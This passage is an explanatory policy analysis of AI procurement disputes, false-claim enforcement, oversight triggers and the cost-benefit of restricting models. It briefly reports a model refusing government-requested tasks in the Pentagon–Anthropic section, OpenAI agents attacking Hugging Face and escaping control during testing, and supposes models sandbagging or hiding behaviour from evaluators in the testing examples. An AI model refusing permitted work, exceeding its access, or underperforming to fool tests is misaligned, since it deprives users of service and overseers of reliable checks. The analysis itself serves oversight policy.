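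GSA removed most references to the principles from its final clause. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the government still reserves the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final version left less room for political misuse than the earlier drafts (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). An agency could reduce that risk further by publishing its test questions and scoring rules after the purchase.

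### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

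The government argues that a military must be able to rely on its tools in the middle of an operation. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one of the statutes (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation already under way. In the majority's view, the president and defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks, and the statute covers a supplier's actions whatever its motives.

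Anthropic argued from its own training and testing that Claude wasn't safe for the two uses, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. A month before the appeals ruling, Judge Rita Lin found the designation under the other statute unlawful. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls it retaliation for the company's public criticism. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a risk, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards.

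The two rulings concern different statutes, and their facts are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's version of Claude, but a model can still refuse a task because of its training. CCIA, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling could turn any supplier with firm licence terms into a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued similarly in dissent that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate, deceptive subversion.

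Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. It could therefore already avoid terms it couldn't accept, and it needed the designation only to do more than switch suppliers. The government later narrowed its position. According to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI*, government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The case matters for testing because a buyer needs to know when a supplier thinks its product isn't ready for a use. If such a warning can cost a company far more than the contract, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet. But the Pentagon was right to treat a dispute over permitted uses during an operation as a serious problem. Both sides would have been better off if they had listed the permitted uses and tested Claude in them before deploying it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to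 rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

### Should agencies refuse Chinese models?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that one of its 12 recommendations is to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, but this proposal is not law.

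The committees compare Chinese AI models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model could be harder to remove, since a supplier can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The committees also argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. If so, an agency couldn't rely on its acceptance test to find the problem.

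Opponents of rules based on origin point out that an agency can run an open-weight model on its own servers, where the developer never sees the data. DeepSeek's own app, by contrast, sends users' data to China, and Australia banned it from government devices in February 2025. In comments on GSA's clause, Nvidia wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it sells chips to people who run open models. A ban would also raise costs, since the committees themselves found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

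Some of the committees' evidence doesn't support a purchasing ban. The committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars, and they describe attackers who used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks. But criminals can download these models regardless of what federal agencies buy. The risk of hidden behaviour is more relevant, though tests haven't demonstrated it for most routine uses. It matters most where a model can change code or control equipment, because a single hidden fault could do great damage.

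GSA's clause doesn't require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose code and training data anyone can inspect. The exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights, as DeepSeek does. This distinction is sensible because it rewards developers for providing evidence, although few of the most capable models are fully open.

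Any restriction also depends on agencies knowing which models they already use. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. Agencies could require one from every supplier without waiting for Congress to decide on a ban.

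## Penalties for false or misleading claims

Laws against deception protect customers and investors in general, while a contract protects only the agency that signed it. Most of these laws are much older than AI. A regulator can often use them without testing the product, because a company that makes a factual claim is supposed to have evidence for it already.

### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its substantiation rule requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim is objective if evidence could show it to be true or false, so "98 percent accurate" counts but "the smartest assistant ever" doesn't. How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of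 getting the evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement cites a test, the company must have at least that test as evidence.

A company that guesses can break the rule even if its guess is right. The FTC can therefore win by showing that the company's evidence was inadequate, which is usually easier than proving the true figure.

Securities law prohibits raising money with false statements that are material, meaning they would matter to a reasonable investor, or with half-truths that mislead by leaving something out. These rules cover private start-ups as well as listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can win some civil cases by showing carelessness, but criminal fraud requires intent.

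European consumer law also lets authorities demand proof of a factual claim. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that mislead consumers up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. The fines in the EU's AI Act also apply to developers that give the European Commission misleading answers to a formal request, even if no customer sees those answers.

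### Two accuracy claims

Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI model had written a text. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the company's claim that the tool was more than 98 percent accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text, its accuracy was around 53 percent, little better than chance.

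Workado settled, and the FTC later approved the final order. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work without evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters because a detector that recognises text from last year's models may miss text from this year's. Workado must also keep its evidence, describe it online within a day of making a claim and tell customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years but imposes no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order.

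In September 2024 Texas settled a similar case with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes. At least four large Texas hospitals used its products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the state's view that the advertised rate was "likely inaccurate". Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed the rate was accurate.

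The number of severe errors consistent with the claim depends heavily on whether the 100,000 refers to summaries or statements. Pieces had generated about 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, fewer than 54 of them should contain a severe error. If it was per statement and each summary contained 50 statements, there could be almost 2,700 such errors. The settlement addresses this problem by requiring Pieces to explain what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, but Pieces paid nothing.

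### Two claims to investors

Presto Automation told investors that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking and completed more than 95 percent of orders without intervention. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) reports that in the first version built on Presto's own technology, people, mostly in the Philippines and India, entered every order. A more advanced version still needed them for about 70 percent of orders. Presto's 95 percent figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, and even on that measure its own technology averaged 85 percent by December 2023.

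Presto's executives knew about the problem, and in January 2023 one raised the concern that the company was telling investors about 95 percent accuracy when the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the law again but imposed no fine, after considering its poor finances, its cooperation and its corrections.

Prosecutors treated a similar claim far more severely. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Saniger allegedly raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases "without human intervention", when the automation rate was "effectively zero". According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real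 Test*, the government also alleges that Nate processed investors' orders first to make the app seem to work smoothly, in which case investors who tried it would have learned little about its ordinary service.

Saniger pleaded not guilty to the two charges, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* attributes the difference between his treatment and Presto's to prosecutors' growing confidence in AI cases. The alleged concealment probably matters too, since Saniger is accused of restricting access to the automation figures and inventing reasons for the secrecy.

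All four cases depended on fairly simple facts, such as whether a person or a machine had entered an order. Company records or a modest test could establish those facts. A frontier developer's claim that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is much harder to check.

### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that they hid serious risks from users, and its Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable. According to PPC Land, the disputed statements include OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and an advertisement promising parents "always-on teen safety protections". The advertisement is easier to challenge because a court can examine whether the protections existed and worked. The complaint also cites two shootings in which the suspects reportedly asked ChatGPT questions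 during their planning. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support, Action News Jax reported.

California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to a dispute about a frontier safety claim. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent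 reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

Other companies have the same problem. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI described its own safeguards accurately, but it raises the question of why the state sued only OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits that same month, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the state because this law requires them to show that they lost money or property. No court has ruled on the allegations in either November suit.

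### California's ban on false safety statements

SB 53, California's disclosure law, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely calls a model safe could therefore still break the law if nobody had tested it and a reasonable person would have waited for results.

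Lawmakers weakened the ban before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have helped the state find false statements.

The best-known complaint so far is the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure a model's ability to work autonomously for long periods and relied on substitute tests. The state would have to show that OpenAI's reading of its own ambiguous framework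 was unreasonable or insincere. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no penalty under the ban.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will avoid a false claim if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, or

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of being caught and penalised, F is the penalty and G is the extra profit from the false claim. With a 20 percent chance, a $1 million fine weighs only $200,000. The table shows the largest gain that different penalties would deter. The European row assumes a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover and a fine of 3 percent.

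| Maximum penalty | 20% chance of a penalty | 80% chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Earlier version of SB 53: $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| EU AI Act: $600 million | $120 million | $480 million |

If a misleading safety statement let a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, a single SB 53 fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. Making the developer give up the profit as well would lower that threshold only to $200 million, because the condition for deterrence becomes p × (F + G) > G, where p is the chance of detection, F is the fine and G is the extra profit.

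The number of violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many violations in one marketing campaign. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI could therefore face a larger penalty under this older law than under SB 53, although a court would first have to decide how to count the violations in its statements.

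The other way to strengthen a penalty is to raise the chance of detection. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that SB 53 has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Whistleblowers partly fill this gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can now report false statements about a company's framework to the authorities. Government tests and outside evaluators also help by producing evidence to compare with the company's claims.

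The calculation leaves out consequences that may worry executives more than a fine, such as prison, lost customers and private lawsuits. Quinn Emanuel counted 16 AI-related securities class actions filed by investors in 2025, up from seven in 2023. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that exaggerated its AI product, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Prison can deter the head of a start-up that has no money left to pay a fine. Presidential pardons weaken that threat. In March 2025, President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, who had been prosecuted for misleading investors about the company's technology.

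### What these laws miss

A company can avoid most of this liability by being vague, so a law that punishes only specific falsehoods can reward companies for saying less. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one commenter argued that the ban on false or misleading claims does more good than harm if companies must also say something sufficiently detailed about catastrophic risk. That is right, and it means the ban's value depends partly on how much detail disclosure laws require.

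Understating risk is difficult to punish for a different reason. "We think the risk is low" is an opinion about events that may never happen, and a company can hold it sincerely on weak evidence. The substantiation rule partly solves this problem, because an official can ask whether the evidence justified the company's stated confidence. METR made a similar assessment when it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate for ruling out misalignment. A developer that publishes its doubts along with its conclusion rightly has a good defence against a charge of deception.

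Judgments also come late. Presto made its first misleading statements in November 2021, and the SEC's order came 38 months later, after the company had lost its stock-market listing. A frontier model may be obsolete much sooner than that. Courts can issue temporary orders more quickly, but a regulator must first notice the problem and gather enough evidence to persuade a judge. A ban on false statements also does not require anyone to make a model safer. ARI points out that SB 53 does not require a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk to reduce it.

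### Rytr and the charge of overreach

Critics also say regulators have stretched deception law to cover technology they dislike. Their best example is Rytr, an AI writing service. In September 2024 the FTC objected to a feature that wrote detailed customer reviews from very little information. Some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. The final order in December barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners had dissented, arguing that the feature had legitimate uses and that the FTC was punishing a toolmaker for what its customers might do.

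One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman in 2025. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the original complaint didn't meet the law's requirements and that the order burdened innovation.

The reversal was reasonable given what the FTC had alleged. The agency had not accused Rytr of lying about its own product, and although it had shown that the reviews could deceive shoppers, it had not identified any who were deceived. A ban on the whole service was also broader than necessary, since the FTC could have pursued customers who posted fake reviews or required Rytr to limit mass production of reviews. There is still a case for acting against a toolmaker that knows its product is mainly useful for fraud, because tracking down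 thousands of anonymous reviewers is far harder.

The Rytr case has little bearing on false claims about AI products. Under Ferguson, the FTC approved the final Workado order four months before it dropped the Rytr order. A developer that advertises an accuracy figure still needs evidence for it. But the reversal weakens deterrence, because a company that expects the next administration to cancel its penalty will fear it less.

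## Deciding whom to oversee and how strictly

Deception law covers any company that makes factual claims to customers. Publishing safety frameworks, hiring auditors and giving government testers access cost much more, so lawmakers impose these duties on only some developers. The condition that brings a company or model under a rule is called a trigger. Current triggers are based on training compute, revenue, measured capability and field of use.

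### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and applies its strictest model rules to it. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, ten times as high.

A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A standard approximation is

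C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek published these figures for V3, the model from which it built R1. With 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the extra training that produced R1 added little. R1 therefore stayed at about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, although it scored as well as OpenAI's o1 on DeepSeek's reasoning tests. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also fall below California's line on published estimates, according to Schwab and colleagues.

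The AI Act partly allows for such cases. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of business users, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. SB 53 has no equivalent provisions.

Training compute also doesn't measure how much computing power a model gets once it is in use. In UK AISI's hacking tests, larger token budgets alone let the same models complete much longer tasks. The main advantage of the compute trigger is that it takes little work to apply, because the developer already has the records and officials can check them against how many chips it used and for how long.

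### Revenue and spending

SB 53 applies most of its duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares firms that couldn't afford a compliance department, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's work is.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, relied more heavily on revenue than state laws do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, while the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* objects that the bill would exempt large developers with nothing to sell yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

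In its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) added a spending test. A frontier developer counted as "large" if it and its affiliates had taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures were $5 billion and $10 billion. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, said this would let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

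Spending is a better sign than sales that a company can build a frontier model. However, the heavier duties applied only to developers that met both the spending and sales conditions, so one that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would have been exempt. A test of spending alone would cover such a developer.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger measures the abilities that worry officials, so it can catch a dangerous model even if its developer spent little. Executive Order 14409 uses one for hacking ability, but the trigger is classified. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders can't tell which models the unpublished framework covers.

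A trigger based on tested abilities takes the most work to apply. A thorough test takes weeks, and testers first need access to the model. Officials must choose which models to test before they have any results, so they also need a simpler filter. If a test misses an ability that would trigger the rule, officials won't apply the rule to that model.

Capability can also be defined relative to other systems. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition keeps up with progress without anyone having to update a number, but it suits some risks better than others. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent is still dangerous when it is more than a year behind and no longer counts as frontier.

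### Field of use

Some rules depend on what people do with a system. The AI Act's high-risk category includes software for hiring, and the White House's rules for American agencies have a similar "high-impact" category. Such rules cover a small, simple model that treats job applicants unfairly, which a compute threshold would miss. They are easy to apply to a specialised product but much harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose developer may not know what customers use it for.

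Oversight based on a model's field of use also misses harm that happens before the model has any customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when the models had no field of use. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness in the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU. The rules prohibited uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm.

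### Three invented developers

The table applies these triggers to three imaginary companies.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Chatbot and coding agent | General model, offered free | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Annual revenue | $8 billion | None | $20 million |
| Hacking ability | Dangerous | Dangerous | Low |
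| **EU compute line** | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **California compute line** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **$500 million revenue line** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Hacking threshold** | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Use in hiring** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Birch is the hard case because its model is as dangerous as Alder's, but the company has no revenue and stays below California's compute threshold. Officials could confirm its compute without seeing the model. If Birch ran 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip averaged 40 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total.

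Cedar adapted its model from another company's open-weight model, which accounts for nearly all of the training compute. Cedar's case shows why rules based on how AI is used should stay separate from rules about catastrophic risk. A hacking test would be a waste of money for Cedar, but a check for unfair rankings would be worthwhile.

For general-purpose models, triggers that are easy to measure work best for deciding which models to test, and the test results can then determine which duties apply. A low compute line, such as Europe's, suits that first step because a model flagged by mistake only has to be tested. Some efficient models will still fall below the line, but officials can reduce that problem by testing promising open-weight models whatever their size, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's.

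### Proportionality and gradual enforcement

Once a model is covered, officials still have to decide how strict to be. In European and British law, the main limit is proportionality. The UK Supreme Court's 2013 judgment in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* sets out four questions for a measure that restricts someone's rights:

1. Is the aim important enough?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
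3. Would something less intrusive do?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the people it burdens and the public?

The Treasury had cut off an Iranian bank from Britain's financial markets over fears about nuclear weapons. The court quashed the order, largely because the government hadn't justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk. An official who restricts one AI model but not an equally capable rival could face the same objection. American courts don't generally apply this test to business regulation, but they can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if it lacks a reasoned basis.

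Gradual enforcement puts the third question into practice. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe a pyramid in which regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. For an AI developer, the steps might be:

1. Advice and private talks
2. A demand for documents or a test
3. An order to fix a problem by a set date
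4. A fine
5. Limits on who can use the model
6. Withdrawal from the market

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers at every step, up to requiring a provider to withdraw or recall a model. UK AISI can only advise, and most countries are in a similar position. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find.

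Starting gently saves effort, since many companies will fix a problem once it's pointed out. It also creates a record that helps justify a harsher step later. But milder steps work better if the company believes the regulator will use the harsher ones. They also take time, so officials shouldn't have to begin with a letter if AI agents are already breaking into other companies' systems. For an open-weight model, the last step is no longer possible after release, so any strong restriction has to come before it. Proportionality allows this, because a milder measure that comes too late isn't a real alternative.

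### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would give American officials more of these powers, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
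|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Trigger | In the July text, 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | "Advanced" models | "Frontier" models |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main power | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Approval before any release | Binding standards, and power to block release |

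The two newest proposals are much clearer about the powers they would create than about when those powers would apply. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises safety requirements for frontier models but gives no numerical threshold. Hashim and colleagues also give no threshold for MONITOR, which Schiff announced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The choice of threshold matters a great deal because, if the SAFE AI Act used California's compute threshold, its government evaluators would never visit Birch.

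FRONTIER began as a joint bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan later revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to Policy Gradients, which praised the July version, the bill's duties rose with a developer's size. Every large developer had to hire an auditor to certify that it was following its own safety framework. For the very large ones, a licensed verifier also had to judge whether the framework was good enough, since a company could otherwise pass its audit by following a weak one.

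The July version also had strong procedural protections for developers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a developer facing an emergency order could ask for a fast hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting thirty days could thus bring a fine of up to $300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

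That version would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risk. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

MONITOR is the strictest about permission, because a developer would need approval even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model. SAFE AI covers more of what developers do internally. Its evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally, which might have caught problems like those at OpenAI in July. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The testing centre, still called CAISI in the proposal's text, could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively let it ban fully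 automated AI research.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. The hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times longer over those 18 months if their length kept doubling every 4.7 months, UK AISI's slower estimate. Meanwhile, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

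### When restriction is worth its cost

Officials can make the question of fair balance more precise with a simple calculation. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, an unrestricted release will cause $10 billion of harm. Restricting the model costs $200 million in lost benefits and averts 80 percent of the harm, or $8 billion. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, restriction pays when

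p × $8,000 million > $200 million,

which means when p is above 200/8,000, or 2.5 percent. At 5 percent, restriction averts an expected $400 million of harm for $200 million, so without further evidence the official should restrict the model.

A test might show that the official doesn't need to restrict the model. Suppose it flags 90 percent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The test flags 45 of the dangerous models and 95 of the harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 45/140, or 32 percent, chance of being dangerous. It clears 5 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones, so a cleared model has a 5/860, or 0.6 percent, chance of being dangerous. The official should restrict the model if the test flags it and release it if the test clears it.

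The table shows the average cost per model of each policy, in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Cost of restriction | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Restrict without a test | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Follow a test with 90% sensitivity | 28 | 140 | 168 |
| Follow a test with 50% sensitivity | 24 | 300 | 324 |

The better test lowers the cost from $300 million to $168 million, so it is worth $132 million, minus the cost of the test itself and any delay. Nearly all of the benefit comes from not restricting harmless models.

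In the last row, sensitivity falls to 50 percent, perhaps because the model deliberately underperforms, while specificity stays at 90 percent. A negative result now leaves a 2.8 percent chance of danger, above the 2.5 percent line. The official should therefore restrict the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Releasing the model after a negative result would cost $24 million more on average than restricting it without a test.

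The test is useful if its sensitivity exceeds about 56 percent. An official who thinks sensitivities of 50 and 90 percent are equally likely can use the average, 70 percent, which makes the test worth $54 million. Trying the test on models that researchers have built to hide an ability would give some evidence of its true sensitivity.

Even the better test is worth running only if the chance that the model is dangerous, as estimated before testing, is between about 0.3 and 19 percent. Below that range, the official should release the model whatever the result, and above it they should restrict the model whatever the result. A good trigger therefore selects models whose danger is uncertain enough that a test could change the decision.

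### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the chance that a new model is dangerous, but the calculation helps slightly because the official only has to judge whether that chance is above or below 2.5 percent. This threshold depends on estimates of harm that are just as uncertain. If the harm would be $100 billion, restriction is worthwhile at any chance above 0.25 percent. Much of the harm might be deaths, and putting a dollar value on those is a moral judgement.

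Restricting a model averts a smaller share of the harm if a similar open-weight model is already online, because an attacker can use that one instead. If restriction averted only 20 percent of the harm, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was above 10 percent, so the official should release the model in the example. Developers often argue that a similar model is already available, and officials can check this by comparing the two models.

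The example also treats restriction as all or nothing. Suppose that extra filters and monitoring would cost $40 million and avert half of the harm. At a 5 percent chance of danger, their net benefit is $210 million, slightly more than the $200 million from full restriction. After a positive result from the better test, full restriction is clearly best, with a net benefit of about $2.4 billion against $1.6 billion. As in gradual enforcement, stronger evidence justifies a stronger measure.

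Adding up dollars leaves out who bears the losses. The developer and its customers pay for a restriction, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. The calculation also leaves out how developers respond. If a positive result is expensive for a company, it has a reason to train its next model to pass the test. And the calculation treats the decision as final. An official can often lift a restriction later but can't take back an open-weight release, which favours caution when better evidence is likely to arrive soon.

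Under FRONTIER's July text, which requires a similar comparison, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The independent verifiers would have to estimate those quantities, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Publishing the main assumptions would show whether they disagreed about the model or about the value of what it might damage.

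### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A threshold set in law can become outdated. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but only lawmakers can adopt them.

FRONTIER's July text required a review of its thresholds at least every two years, with a published explanation. A change couldn't take effect until at least 180 days after publication. The regulator could raise the thresholds but never lower them. Raising them makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models cross them. But better training methods can make a dangerous model possible with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years from now, far below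 the threshold.

The same text required the regulator to consider improvements in training efficiency, so the regulator might identify this problem and have no power to fix it. The limit does protect companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its own authority, but letting the regulator lower a threshold only with Congress's approval would give them much of the same protection.

Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider the whole law. That gives them a chance to drop duties that turned out to be useless, but a useful law can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it, and it came back into force only in November.

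Expiry dates are safer for individual restrictions than for the regulator's basic powers. For example, an order limiting a model could lapse after six months unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. The developer then wouldn't remain bound by an old test result, and the regulator could still act if a new danger appeared.

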